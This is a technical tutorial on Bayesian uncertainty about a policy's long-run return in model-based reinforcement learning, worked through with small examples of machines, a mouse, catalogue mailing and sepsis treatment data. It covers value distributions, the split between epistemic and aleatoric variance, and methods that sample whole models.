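# Bayesian uncertainty about a policy's long-run return in model-based reinforcement learning

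## Estimating a policy's long-run return from a learned model

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, or a robot that a program controls) learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent uses its experience to build a model of its environment, then uses the model to predict how well a policy, or way of behaving, would do over the long run. Because experience is limited, the model and its predictions are never quite right. The Bayesian approach considers a range of possible environments and assigns each a probability. The policy's predicted long-run return differs between these environments, and the spread of the predictions measures how uncertain the estimate is.

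### Values in a known environment

A sequential decision problem is usually described as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ (the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$), a reward function $r(s, a)$, and a discount factor $0 \le \gamma < 1$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This assumption is less restrictive than it sounds because, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, one can always enlarge the state to include whatever part of the past matters.

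A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy from some starting state produces a trajectory of states, actions and rewards. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along that one trajectory:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.8$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a tenth as much as an immediate one. Discounting also keeps the sum finite, since the return is at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ if no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$.

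Chance in the environment and in the policy makes the return vary from one trajectory to the next. The value averages over that chance. It is the expected return of a policy from a given state in one given environment:

$$V^{\pi,P}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

*Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) writes a policy's value with a superscript $P$. Most textbooks omit the superscript because they assume one environment. It is needed when there are several candidates for $P$, because the same policy then has a different value in each.

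Nobody has to add up infinitely many rewards to find a value. The values of neighbouring states constrain one another through the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')\right]$$

The value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. This gives one linear equation per state, so school algebra is enough to solve a problem with few states.

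Take a workshop with one machine, which on any morning either works (W) or is broken (B). The policy is fixed: run the machine if it works, call the repairer if it does not. A working day earns 1 and a broken day earns 0. A working machine breaks overnight with probability 1/8, a broken one is back in order the next morning with probability 1/4, and $\gamma = 0.8$. The two Bellman equations are

$$V(W) = 1 + 0.8\left[\tfrac{7}{8}V(W) + \tfrac{1}{8}V(B)\right]$$

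$$V(B) = 0 + 0.8\left[\tfrac{1}{4}V(W) + \tfrac{3}{4}V(B)\right]$$

The second equation reduces to $0.4\,V(B) = 0.2\,V(W)$, so a broken machine is worth half as much as a working one. Substituting $V(B) = V(W)/2$ into the first equation gives $V(W) = 1 + 0.75\,V(W)$, so $V(W) = 4$ and $V(B) = 2$. Individual returns can differ widely from these values. A machine that never breaks has a return of 5, while one that fails on the first night and stays out of order for weeks has a return of little more than 1.

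### Values from a learned model

The workshop's owner would not know that the breakdown probability is 1/8. A dynamics model is a learned rule that predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and action. For a problem this small, it can be a table of observed frequencies. For a robot, it is more likely to be a neural network that maps joint positions and motor commands to a probability distribution over the next joint positions. Many authors, including Luis and colleagues, treat the reward function as known and only the transitions as uncertain.

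There are two ways to evaluate a policy with such a model. One is to put the estimated probabilities into the Bellman equation and solve it. The other is to use the model to simulate trajectories, called rollouts, and average their returns, which also works when there are too many states to list. Discounting limits how long the rollouts need to be. In the workshop, rewards after day 20 add at most 0.06 to the return.

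Planning searches for actions or policies whose predicted return is high. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, sort the methods into four groups. Methods in the first group choose each action by looking ahead in the model and never learn an explicit policy. Those in the second differentiate through the rollouts to improve a policy directly. The third group uses short rollouts to sharpen value estimates, and the fourth uses them as extra training data for a model-free learner. The fourth approach goes back to Richard Sutton's Dyna system of 1991, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts as an influential early approach in a review prompted by the use of learned world models in language-model agents.

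Learning a model is attractive because it can reduce the real-world data needed. Model-free methods, which learn a policy or its values directly from experience, may need many interactions with the real world. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) cite some evidence that learning a model first gives better results from less data. They add that model-free methods may do better where good policies have a simpler structure than the dynamics, and that researchers disagree about this. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a recent model-based success with a small, unstable one-wheeled robot. After 11 minutes of real-world driving, its learned policy raced substantially better than a conventional controller.

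The cost is that errors in the model pass into the value. Suppose the owner has watched the machine through 14 working days and seen one breakdown. The observed frequency is 1/14. If the repair probability is known to be 1/4 and $p$ stands for the breakdown probability, the Bellman equations give

$$V(W) = \frac{5}{1 + 2p}$$

so the learned model puts the value at 4.375. If the true probability is 1/8, the real value is 4. If it is 1/4, the real value is 3.33 and the estimate is 31% too high. That would be bad luck, but not remarkable luck: a machine that breaks down one night in four gives exactly one breakdown in 14 nights about 8% of the time.

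More data makes the values computed from a learned model more accurate, but slowly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) measures this on a problem in which an engine has low or high mileage and its owner can keep or replace it. Of the four combinations of state and action, only keeping a low-mileage engine has a random outcome. Over 200 repetitions, the average error in the computed optimal value was 0.50 with 25 samples of each state and action, and 0.036 with 5,000. Using 200 times the data therefore reduced the error about 14-fold, which is close to the square-root rate at which the error in estimating a single probability shrinks. The learned model led to the correct policy in every repetition, even when the computed value was wrong, so a correct policy is no evidence that its predicted value is accurate.

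The engine's owner had an easy choice. Where there are many policies to compare, planning tends to make the errors worse. Imagine a hundred policies that are equally good in reality, each with its own random error in the model's estimate. The policy with the highest estimate is the one with the most flattering error, and that is the one the planner picks. The field's name for this is model exploitation. Frauenknecht and colleagues write it as a lower bound on the true expected return,

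$$\eta(\pi) \ge \hat{\eta}(\pi) - C$$

where $\hat{\eta}(\pi)$ is the expected return under the model and $C$ is the most by which the model can overstate it. The constant $C$ grows with the mismatch between the model's transitions and the real ones. In practice nobody can compute that mismatch, because the real transitions are exactly what the agent does not know. The agent needs some estimate of its own ignorance instead.

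### Bayes' rule for transitions

Bayes' rule supplies one. The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over transition functions that reflects what it believes before seeing data. After it observes data $D$, the posterior is

$$p(P \mid D) \propto p(D \mid P)\, p(P)$$

which is the form that *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) uses for an MDP with unknown dynamics. Each candidate environment gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted what happened.

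Silver (1963), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, has a pleasant example with only two candidates. A mouse moves between two connected cages, and it is one of two identical-looking mice with known habits. Mouse 1 stays put in the first cage with probability 0.1 and leaves the second with probability 0.7. For mouse 2 the figures are 0.5 and 0.4. The observer starts out 80% sure that it is mouse 1, then sees the animal stay in the first cage twice, leave it twice, and come back from the second cage twice. Mouse 1 would produce those moves with probability $0.1^2 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.7^2 \approx 0.004$, and mouse 2 with probability $0.5^2 \times 0.5^2 \times 0.4^2 = 0.01$. Weighting by the prior gives 0.0032 against 0.0020, so the probability of mouse 1 falls from 0.80 to about 0.61. (Silver prints 0.137, which comes from a misplaced decimal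 point.)

Usually any probability between 0 and 1 is possible, not just a few candidates. The arithmetic stays easy if the prior comes from the right family, which for a transition with two outcomes is the Beta distribution. Its two parameters behave like counts. The workshop owner could start with Beta(1, 1), which treats all breakdown probabilities as equally plausible and amounts to one imaginary breakdown and one imaginary quiet night. The 14 real nights add one breakdown and 13 quiet nights, so the posterior is Beta(2, 14), with a mean of 2/16, or 1/8.

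When there are more than two possible next states, the Dirichlet distribution, which Silver calls the multidimensional Beta, replaces the Beta. If $m_{ij}$ is the prior parameter for moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and the agent has seen that move $f_{ij}$ times, the updated parameter is $m_{ij} + f_{ij}$. In an MDP, each state-action pair has its own set of parameters. The posterior mean probability of a next state is its updated parameter divided by the sum of the updated parameters in that set. Using these means for all the transition probabilities gives the posterior-mean model.

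For the workshop, the posterior-mean model gives a value of 4. This is correct if the true breakdown probability is 1/8, but the owner cannot know whether it is. The posterior puts 90% probability on a breakdown rate between 0.024 and 0.28, which corresponds to values of $V(W)$ from about 4.8 down to 3.2. The prior accounts for the whole difference between 4 and the 4.375 that came from the raw frequency. After a thousand nights, the prior would hardly matter.

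### Two kinds of uncertainty

The owner is unsure whether the machine will break tonight and also how often machines like this one break. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) explains the difference between these two kinds of uncertainty with a coin. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next flip. This is aleatoric uncertainty, randomness that remains however much data there is. Someone handed an unfamiliar coin also does not know whether it is biased. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data, and a thousand flips would remove nearly all of it.

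*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the line between the two is unambiguous only within a chosen model, since someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the flip better than chance. In an MDP, the line depends on what the state includes. If the owner fits a temperature sensor to the machine and adds its reading to the state, some breakdowns that looked random may become predictable.

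Once the states are fixed, though, the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is clear enough to work with. The aleatoric part is the randomness in the transitions and in the policy's choices. For model-based methods, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes the epistemic part as uncertainty about the transition function, the reward function or both. A single MDP cannot represent this epistemic part, which is the reason Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) give for surveying richer models in *Decision-making under uncertainty*.

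Which kind of uncertainty matters depends on the purpose. A doctor who wants to avoid bad outcomes for an individual patient cares about the aleatoric noise in a treatment's results. An agent deciding where to gather more data cares about epistemic uncertainty, because exploring something that is merely random teaches it nothing.

### From Markov chains to neural networks

The Bayesian treatment predates the modern use of the term "reinforcement learning". *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* (Duff and Barto, 1996) traces the solution in principle to Bellman and Kalaba, who in 1959 made the agent's information part of the state. The computation grows exponentially with the planning horizon, so most later work approximates it. In a 1963 report, Silver put Beta-type priors on transition probabilities and, where he could not derive results algebraically, sampled whole transition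 matrices to study the long-run behaviour they implied. Two years later Cozzolino and colleagues proposed planning with the mean probabilities and updating after each step, but recognised that this method may never try a good policy that looks bad at first. Martin's *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (1967) treated the subject at book length. Reinforcement learning researchers took it up again in the late 1990s, when Dearden and colleagues computed distributions over values from Dirichlet beliefs about the transitions. In 2000 Strens suggested sampling one model from the posterior and acting on it for a while. Tables of counts are unsuited to robots with continuous positions and speeds. In 2011 Deisenroth and Rasmussen's PILCO algorithm used a Gaussian process, a distribution over smooth functions, as its dynamics model. By 2018 Chua and colleagues were using ensembles, sets of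 separately trained neural networks whose disagreement serves as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty.

Counts, Gaussian processes and ensembles all measure uncertainty about the next step, but the workshop owner and the robot designer want to know about the long run. To get from one to the other, we have to define uncertainty about a policy's value, compute it when there are too many states to do the algebra by hand, and decide whether to trust the result.

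## The distribution of values and how it differs from the distribution of returns

The workshop owner's posterior over models implies a distribution of the policy's value, called the value distribution. The range of plausible values, from about 3.2 to 4.8, is an interval of this distribution. The interval's width comes entirely from ignorance about the environment. Luck affects the return, which has its own distribution.

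### From a distribution over models to a distribution over values

To draw one number from the value distribution, draw a transition function $P$ from the posterior and compute the policy's value $V^{\pi,P}(s)$ in that environment. Repeating this with a fresh $P$ each time gives numbers that follow the value distribution. In symbols, the probability that the value lies in a set of numbers $B$ is

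$$\mu^{\pi}_s(B) = \Pr\left(V^{\pi,P}(s) \in B\right), \qquad P \sim p(P \mid D)$$

Luis and colleagues define the distribution of values as the pushforward of the posterior through the value function, which is the distribution of the function's output when its input is drawn from the posterior. The input is a whole environment, and the output is a single number, the policy's value in that environment. If several environments give the same value, their probabilities add up. Even complete ignorance about a room that the policy never enters therefore adds nothing to the spread of values.

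One draw of $P$ fixes the value of every state, so *Inferential Induction* (Jorge, Eriksson and colleagues, 2020) defines the distribution over the entire value function. In the workshop, a broken machine has half the value of a working one at every breakdown rate, so drawing the two values independently would produce pairs that are impossible in any environment.

Now take a simpler machine, one that nobody repairs. It earns 1 in every step while it runs. After each step it keeps running with probability $p$, and otherwise it stops for good. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of a running machine satisfies $V = 1 + 0.99\,p\,V$, so

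$$V = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99\,p}$$

The machine comes from one of two makers, and nobody can tell which by looking. The weak make has $p = 0.90$, the sturdy make has $p = 0.98$, and the buyer considers them equally likely. A weak machine is worth 9.2 and a sturdy one 33.6, so the value distribution consists of those two numbers with probability one half each. Its mean is 21.4, which is not near either value, and its standard deviation is 12.2.

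### Returns, values and predictions

Suppose the buyer learns that the machine is of the weak make. The value distribution collapses to the single number 9.2, but the return stays uncertain because the machine may run for one step or for thirty. A machine that earns for $n$ steps has a return of $(1 - 0.99^n)/0.01$, which is 1 for the shortest life and approaches 100 for the longest. The return distribution gives the probabilities of these returns with $p$ fixed at 0.90. A sturdy machine has a different return distribution. Distributional reinforcement learning, which grew quickly after a 2017 paper by Bellemare and colleagues, estimates return distributions. Some people have confused these with value distributions because the names are similar.

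A buyer who does not know the make, and who wants to forecast what this particular machine will earn, needs the predictive distribution:

$$p(G \mid D) = \int p(G \mid P)\, p(P \mid D)\, dP$$

The posterior predictive distribution of the return averages the return distributions of all the candidate environments, weighted by their posterior probabilities. For the machine, it is an equal mixture of the two candidates' return distributions. The return has a 25% chance of falling below 5 and a 13% chance of exceeding 50, though no candidate value lies in either region. The interval from 9.2 to 33.6 covers the whole value distribution, but the next return falls inside it only 38% of the time. The interval correctly describes the average return over many machines of one make, but it is a poor forecast of the return from a single machine.

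### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance divides the variance of the predictive distribution into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(G \mid D) = \operatorname{Var}_P\left(\mathbb{E}[G \mid P]\right) + \mathbb{E}_P\left[\operatorname{Var}(G \mid P)\right]$$

Since $\mathbb{E}[G \mid P]$ is the value, the first part is the variance of the value distribution, which is the epistemic variance. The remaining part is the aleatoric variance, averaged over the environments consistent with the data.

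For the machine, the epistemic variance is $12.2^2$, or about 149. The aleatoric variance takes a little more work. After the first step, the machine either carries on, with a further return that has mean $V$ and the same variance as before, or earns nothing more. This gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(G \mid p) = 0.99^2\left[p(1-p)V^2 + p\operatorname{Var}(G \mid p)\right]$$

which is easy to solve for the variance. The results are as follows.

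| | Weak make ($p = 0.90$) | Sturdy make ($p = 0.98$) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 9.2 | 33.6 | 21.4 |
| Variance of the return | 63 | 548 | 305 |

The total variance is 149 + 305, or about 454, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 21.3. The standard deviations of the two parts, 12.2 and 17.5, do not sum to this figure.

Which part matters depends largely on how many times the policy will be run. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) call the aleatoric part "internal" variance and the epistemic part "parametric" variance in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*. They studied a mail-order company, which cares about average profit over many customers. Random differences between customers average out, but an error in the estimated response rates affects the forecast for all of them. Similarly, if someone buys 100 machines from one maker, the average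 return per machine has a variance of 149 + 305/100, or about 152, and buying more machines will never bring it below 149.

Data reduce the epistemic part. Suppose another machine from the same maker is still running after 20 steps. A sturdy machine lasts that long with probability 0.67 and a weak one with probability 0.12, so the probability that the make is sturdy rises from 0.50 to 0.85, and the epistemic variance falls from 149 to 77. The average aleatoric variance rises from 305 to 473 because the sturdy make, which is now more likely, has more variable returns. The total variance rises to about 550, so the buyer's forecast for a single machine is less certain even though the buyer knows more about the make.

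*Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2023) describes what goes wrong when an agent explores using the distribution of returns instead of the distribution of values. A standard method adds an allowance for uncertainty to each action's estimated value and chooses the action with the highest total. An allowance based on uncertainty about the value shrinks as the agent tries the action, but one based on the variability of the return does not, so the agent keeps going back to the action whose return varies most.

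The split is exact, but variances leave out much about a distribution. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) criticises variance-based measures in general for summarising uncertainty through second moments alone. A normal distribution with the machine's mean and standard deviation would put half its probability between 13.1 and 29.6, where the actual value distribution has none. It would also give a 4% chance of a negative value, which is impossible because the machine's rewards are never negative.

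### The mean value and the value of the mean model

Averaging the models before computing the value can give a different result from averaging the values. The two makes have an average running probability of 0.94, and the posterior-mean model with $p = 0.94$ gives a value of 14.4, whereas the mean of the value distribution is 21.4. This difference can reverse a decision for an owner who cares only about the average outcome. If someone offers 18 for the machine, an owner using the posterior-mean model would sell it, but one who averages the values of the two makes would keep it.

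The gap arises because the value is a convex function of $p$. Raising $p$ from 0.94 to 0.98 adds 19.1 to the value, while lowering it to 0.90 subtracts only 5.2. By Jensen's inequality, the average value over the distribution of $p$ is therefore at least as large as the value at the average $p$.

Under the posterior-mean model, the machine has a 4.5% chance of surviving 50 steps. The correct figure is 18%, the average of 36% for the sturdy make and 0.5% for the other. A machine that has already lasted 40 steps is almost certainly sturdy and will probably last much longer, but under the posterior-mean model it is as likely to stop at the next step as a new one. Redrawing $p$ from the posterior at every step of a simulation would produce the same error, because the machine's make would change at random between steps, giving it a 0.94 probability of surviving each one. *Offline Policy Optimization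 with Posterior Sampling* (2026) defines separate objectives for redrawing transitions and for holding one model fixed throughout an episode.

The gap can also have the opposite sign. If running the machine gave a reward of −1 per step, all the values would change sign, the function would be concave, and the posterior-mean model would overestimate the mean value.

Luis and colleagues state that the mean value equals the value of the posterior-mean model if the posterior treats the transition probabilities of different state-action pairs as independent and no trajectory visits a state twice. Each unknown probability then enters a trajectory's probability at most once, and the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. The machine breaks the second condition because it returns to the state "running" repeatedly, with the same $p$ each time. The probability of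 surviving two steps is $p^2$, whose mean is 0.8852, while the square of the mean of $p$ is 0.8836. This difference is negligible, but after 50 steps the corresponding figures differ by a factor of four.

Most interesting problems have cycles, so the size of the gap matters in practice. In the workshop, with a discount factor of 0.8 and 14 nights of data, the mean of the value distribution is 4.06 and the posterior-mean model gives 4, so the gap is tiny.

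### Approximating the bias and the variance

Mannor and colleagues derived formulas for the size of the gap and for the variance, using only the estimated model and the uncertainty of its entries. Their main analysis examines how the estimated value would vary from one dataset to another with the true environment held fixed, so it is not Bayesian. Their electronic companion gives a Bayesian version with nearly the same formulas, and this is the version that describes the value distribution.

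Let $\hat{P}$ be the posterior-mean transition matrix under a fixed policy, and write the unknown true matrix as $P = \hat{P} + \Delta$. The error $\Delta$ has a posterior mean of zero. The value is the solution of the Bellman equations in matrix form, $V = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} R$, where $R$ lists the expected immediate rewards. Define $X = (I - \gamma \hat{P})^{-1}$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the expected discounted number of visits to state $j$ from a start in state $i$. The inverse then expands into a series in the error:

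$$(I - \gamma\hat{P} - \gamma\Delta)^{-1} = X + \gamma X\Delta X + \gamma^2 X\Delta X\Delta X + \dots$$

Multiplying by $R$ turns the leading term into $\hat{V}$, the value of the posterior-mean model. The term linear in $\Delta$ averages to zero. The quadratic term does not, since positive and negative errors both contribute to it, and it supplies the correction. If the rewards are known and depend only on the state, dropping everything beyond it leaves

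$$\mathbb{E}[V] \approx \hat{V} + \gamma^2 X Q \hat{V}, \qquad Q = \mathbb{E}[\Delta X \Delta]$$

$$\operatorname{Cov}(V) \approx X W X^{\top}, \qquad W_{ii} = \gamma^2\, \hat{V}^{\top} C_i \hat{V}$$

where $C_i$ is the posterior covariance matrix of the transition probabilities out of state $i$, and $W$ is zero off the diagonal. For Dirichlet posteriors, the covariances come straight from the counts. Uncertain rewards bring in extra terms.

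In the covariance formula, $W_{ii}$ measures how much uncertainty about the transitions out of state $i$ affects the expected value of the next state, and $X$ propagates that local uncertainty to all the states from which the policy reaches $i$. Uncertainty Bellman equations compute a related sum recursively. As data accumulate, the bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of observations, and the standard deviation in inverse proportion to the square root of that number, so with plenty of data the bias becomes negligible compared with the standard deviation.

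Mannor and colleagues studied how value estimates vary using six years of records on 1.72 million customers of a women's clothing company, which decided every two to three weeks whom to send a catalogue. They sorted customers into 64 states by the recency, frequency and monetary value of their purchases. They then divided the records into 250 subsamples of about 657,000 observations each and used each one to estimate the value of the company's existing policy. With a discount factor of 0.98, the full dataset gave an average value of \$28.54. The 250 estimates had a mean of \$28.65 and a standard deviation of \$0.97. The width of a 95% range for the estimates was therefore about 14% of the value, even with more than half a million observations in each subsample.

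The full-data value fell within one standard deviation, as estimated by the formulas, in 68.8% of subsamples and within two in 95.5%, almost exactly the rates expected from a normal distribution. The formulas became less accurate as the discount factor approached 1. At 0.996, the rates were 63.0% and 92.2%, which Mannor and colleagues attributed to the terms they had dropped.

The machine shows how much worse it can get with little data. There is only one uncertain number, so the matrix series becomes an ordinary geometric series with ratio

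$$\frac{\gamma\Delta}{1 - \gamma\hat{p}} = \frac{0.99 \times (\pm 0.04)}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.94} \approx \pm 0.57$$

Stopping at the quadratic term gives a mean value of 19.1, which closes about two thirds of the gap between 14.4 and 21.4. The variance formula gives 68, less than half of the true variance of 149. The average error in a transition probability is 0.04 here, compared with about 0.0006 in the catalogue data.

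Adding more terms does not always improve the approximation. Suppose the posterior mean is 0.98 but the posterior still gives some probability to 0.93. The ratio for that candidate is about −1.7, so successive terms grow in magnitude without limit, even though the value at $p = 0.93$ is a moderate 12.6. The ratio is large because its denominator, $1 - \gamma\hat{p}$, is small. This happens whenever the policy keeps returning to the same states and the discount factor is close to 1, which is also when long-run uncertainty is largest and an approximation would be most useful. In the workshop example, the quadratic correction gives 4.07 against an exact 4.06, but it was not needed there.

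The formulas also assume that the policy was chosen without using the data. When Mannor and colleagues used the same 1.6 million or so observations to choose the best-looking policy and to evaluate it, the estimate was too high by about 6.3% of the true optimum. They recommend evaluating a chosen policy on data that wasn't used to choose it.

Grünewälder and Obermayer (2009), in *The Optimal Unbiased Value Estimator*, object to a different assumption in the non-Bayesian analysis, that the number of visits to each state is fixed in advance. An agent that follows trajectories does not control this number. Suppose someone watches one machine until it stops after $n$ steps and ignores discounting. The estimated running probability is $1 - 1/n$, which is too low on average. The estimated value is $n$, which is correct on average because the undiscounted value is the expected lifetime. The low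 probability estimate cancels the upward bias that arises because value is a convex function of that probability. With discounting, the cancellation is no longer exact, and Grünewälder and Obermayer show that estimates satisfying the Bellman equation are typically biased in environments with cycles. The objection does not apply to the Bayesian analysis, because the posterior given the observed transitions is the same whether the observer fixed the number of visits beforehand or watched until the machine stopped.

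### Sampling whole models

The definition of the value distribution is already an algorithm, and it needs no series expansion. Jorge and colleagues set it out in a few lines:

1. Choose a policy and a number of models $N$.
2. Draw a complete model from the posterior. With tables of counts, this means one Dirichlet draw for every state-action pair.
3. Compute the policy's value in that model and store it.
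4. After $N$ draws, use the stored values as an approximation of the value distribution.

Sampling works even when there are cycles, whatever the shape of the distribution, and with a discount factor as close to 1 as numerical precision allows. Given a posterior, the only error comes from the finite number of draws, so sampling is the method to check all the approximations against.

Sampling takes a lot of computation because each model requires solving a full set of Bellman equations. Solving them directly takes on the order of $S^3$ operations for $S$ states, and $T$ rounds of repeated updating take on the order of $S^2 A T$ with $A$ actions. For a thousand states, $S^3$ is a billion, which a modern computer can easily handle even several hundred times over. For a million states it is $10^{18}$, and sampling is impractical unless the transitions have some special structure. Luis and colleagues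 call the method simple but inefficient, and look for a recursion that avoids sampling.

The cost seemed considerable even for small problems when Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, a paper first published in 1999, tried what they called naive sampling. Their agent had to sample and solve models afresh as it learned. They solved each sampled model for its own best policy, so their distributions describe the best achievable value, where the value distribution of a fixed policy keeps the same policy in every model. They also proposed two ways to save work:

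- Keep the old models but give each a new weight, according to how well it predicted the latest transition. When the total weight gets too low, the agent draws some new models.
- Repair the old models. One observed transition changes the posterior for only one state-action pair, so the agent redraws that entry in every model and updates the values that depend on it.

In a 56-state maze with a trap, sampling whole models performed best but took about ten times as much computation as repair. Reweighting ran about twice as fast as drawing new samples, but it converged late and in some runs did not converge at all.

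How many models are enough? Valdettaro and Faisal (2024), in *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, derive a guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of averages. To estimate the mean value to within $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to draw

$$N \ge \frac{2V_{\max}^2}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}$$

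models, where $V_{\max} = r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The guarantee covers the worst case and is very conservative. For the machine, $V_{\max}$ is 100, and an error of at most 1 with 95% probability would take about 74,000 models. Going by the actual standard deviation of 12.2, about 570 would do.

Neither number is attainable when every model is a neural network that has to be trained. Practitioners instead use a small ensemble and treat its members as equally likely draws from the posterior, as *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) does. The members may not behave like posterior draws, and even five perfect draws leave a lot of sampling error. In the machine problem, the average of five sampled values has a standard error of 5.5, and one time in 16 all five models are the same make, so the estimated epistemic variance is zero.

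Even if the value distribution were normal, the standard deviation estimated from five models would fall between 0.35 and 1.67 times the true one in 95% of cases. Bad outcomes are even harder to detect. If 10% of the posterior probability belongs to environments in which the policy fails, five models drawn from the posterior will include none of these environments 59% of the time, so the lowest of the five values is not a safe lower limit.

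Dearden and colleagues compared three ways of representing the distribution of values, using 20 models. An agent that used the raw samples failed to find the best strategy in two of ten runs. An agent that smoothed the samples with a kernel estimate, which replaces each sampled value with a small bell curve, did very well. Fitting a single normal distribution made the agent slow to converge. Early in learning, the values were widely spread and strongly skewed, so a normal distribution fitted them badly.

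### Exact moments for each sampled model

Sampled models also provide the aleatoric variance if one computes the variance of the return in each, and the obvious way to do this is to simulate trajectories. But simulation inflates the epistemic variance, because the average return over $m$ rollouts is only an estimate of the model's value, and its error adds $\operatorname{Var}(G \mid P)/m$ to the apparent variance between models. With ten rollouts per model, the machine's epistemic variance would appear to be 179 instead of 149. With one rollout per model, it would appear to be 454, and one could not separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

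When the number of states is finite, Valdettaro and Faisal avoid rollouts altogether. For each sampled model they form the transition matrix $T$ under the policy and compute the values exactly:

$$V = (I - \gamma T)^{-1} r$$

They then use a result that Sobel published in 1982, which gives the variances of the return through a second set of linear equations:

$$\operatorname{Var}(G) = (I - \gamma^2 T)^{-1} u, \qquad u_i = \sum_j T_{ij}\left(r_i + \gamma V_j\right)^2 - V_i^2$$

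Here $u_i$ is the variance contributed by a single step out of state $i$, and the inverse matrix adds up these contributions over future steps. The calculation for the machine above is the one-state case. Across the sampled models, the mean of $V$ estimates the expected value, the variance of $V$ estimates the epistemic variance, and the mean of $\operatorname{Var}(G)$ estimates the aleatoric variance.

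Exact solutions have the greatest advantage over rollouts when the discount factor is close to 1. Truncating a rollout after $T$ steps can change the return by as much as $\gamma^T V_{\max}$. With $\gamma = 0.999$, rewards of at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.001, each rollout would need about 13,800 steps to guarantee a truncation error within the tolerance. Valdettaro and Faisal found that solving the equations was preferable for problems with fewer than a thousand states.

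They tested the method on a small grid where an agent walks beside a cliff and a random push sometimes moves it down. As expected, epistemic uncertainty fell as the dataset grew, and aleatoric uncertainty rose with the frequency of the pushes. An earlier method by Festor and colleagues, which trains an ensemble of neural networks to predict return distributions, failed the same test. Its epistemic uncertainty was always low by the end of training, even with only 25 observed transitions in a grid that has 80 possible ones. All the networks had learned from the same estimated environment, so they came to agree whether or not that estimate was right.

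Valdettaro and Faisal also applied their method to records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model has 752 states and 25 treatment options. The reward is 1 for recovery and 0 for death, and the discount factor is 0.999, so the value is close to the probability of survival.

When an outcome is nearly always 0 or 1, the predictive distribution carries no information about epistemic uncertainty. If every model gives an 80% chance of survival, the epistemic variance is 0 and the aleatoric variance is 0.16. If half the models give 60% and half give 100%, the epistemic variance is 0.04 and the aleatoric variance is 0.12. The total is 0.16 in both cases. Doctors would surely want to know which case they were facing, and they can learn this only from the value distribution.

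The estimated values in the hospital data also depended heavily on the prior. Valdettaro and Faisal first used a Dirichlet prior that treats all next states alike, and chose its parameter, 0.072 per state, to fit the data. Over 752 states, this adds about 54 imaginary transitions for each treatment in each state, while some treatments had only five real ones. Transitions in the resulting model were almost random. A rarely tried treatment that had always gone badly could get a high value, because the prior put most of the probability on next states that had never been observed after it. A more cautious prior, which allowed only death and the next states that occur in the records, gave noticeably different values, and sampling more models would not have shown which prior to believe.

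## Ways to represent belief about the dynamics

A distribution of values is no more reliable than the posterior over models used to compute it. That posterior can be represented by counts, a Gaussian process, a neural network with uncertain weights or an ensemble. These representations tend to agree when there is plenty of data, but without data each relies on its own assumptions, which are not always easy to see.

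### Counts

The workshop's owner might distinguish a worn machine from one in good order. A machine in good order could then be good, worn or broken the next morning. A Dirichlet prior with all three parameters equal to 1 treats every combination of probabilities for these states as equally plausible. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) describes this as a common choice without prior knowledge.

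Over ten nights the machine stays good seven times, becomes worn three times and never breaks. Adding these counts to the prior parameters gives Dirichlet(8, 4, 1), with means of 0.62, 0.31 and 0.08. The posterior still leaves a 5% chance that a good machine breaks on more than 22% of nights. To sample a set of probabilities, Dearden and colleagues draw one number from each of three Gamma distributions, with shape parameters 8, 4 and 1, and divide each by their total.

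If the agent has never tried an action in some state, the posterior there is the prior. A prior that works for three next states can outweigh the data when there are many, as happened with the hospital records. Say a robot on a grid of 100 cells drives north from one cell ten times and reaches the same neighbouring cell each time. With a prior parameter of 1 for every cell, the posterior mean probability of reaching that neighbour is 11/110, or 10%. The other 90% goes to cells that the robot has never reached from there. After 1,000 identical moves, the probability is still only 91%. Dearden and colleagues point out that most actions have few possible results, and that an agent with a Dirichlet prior can need many examples to learn this.

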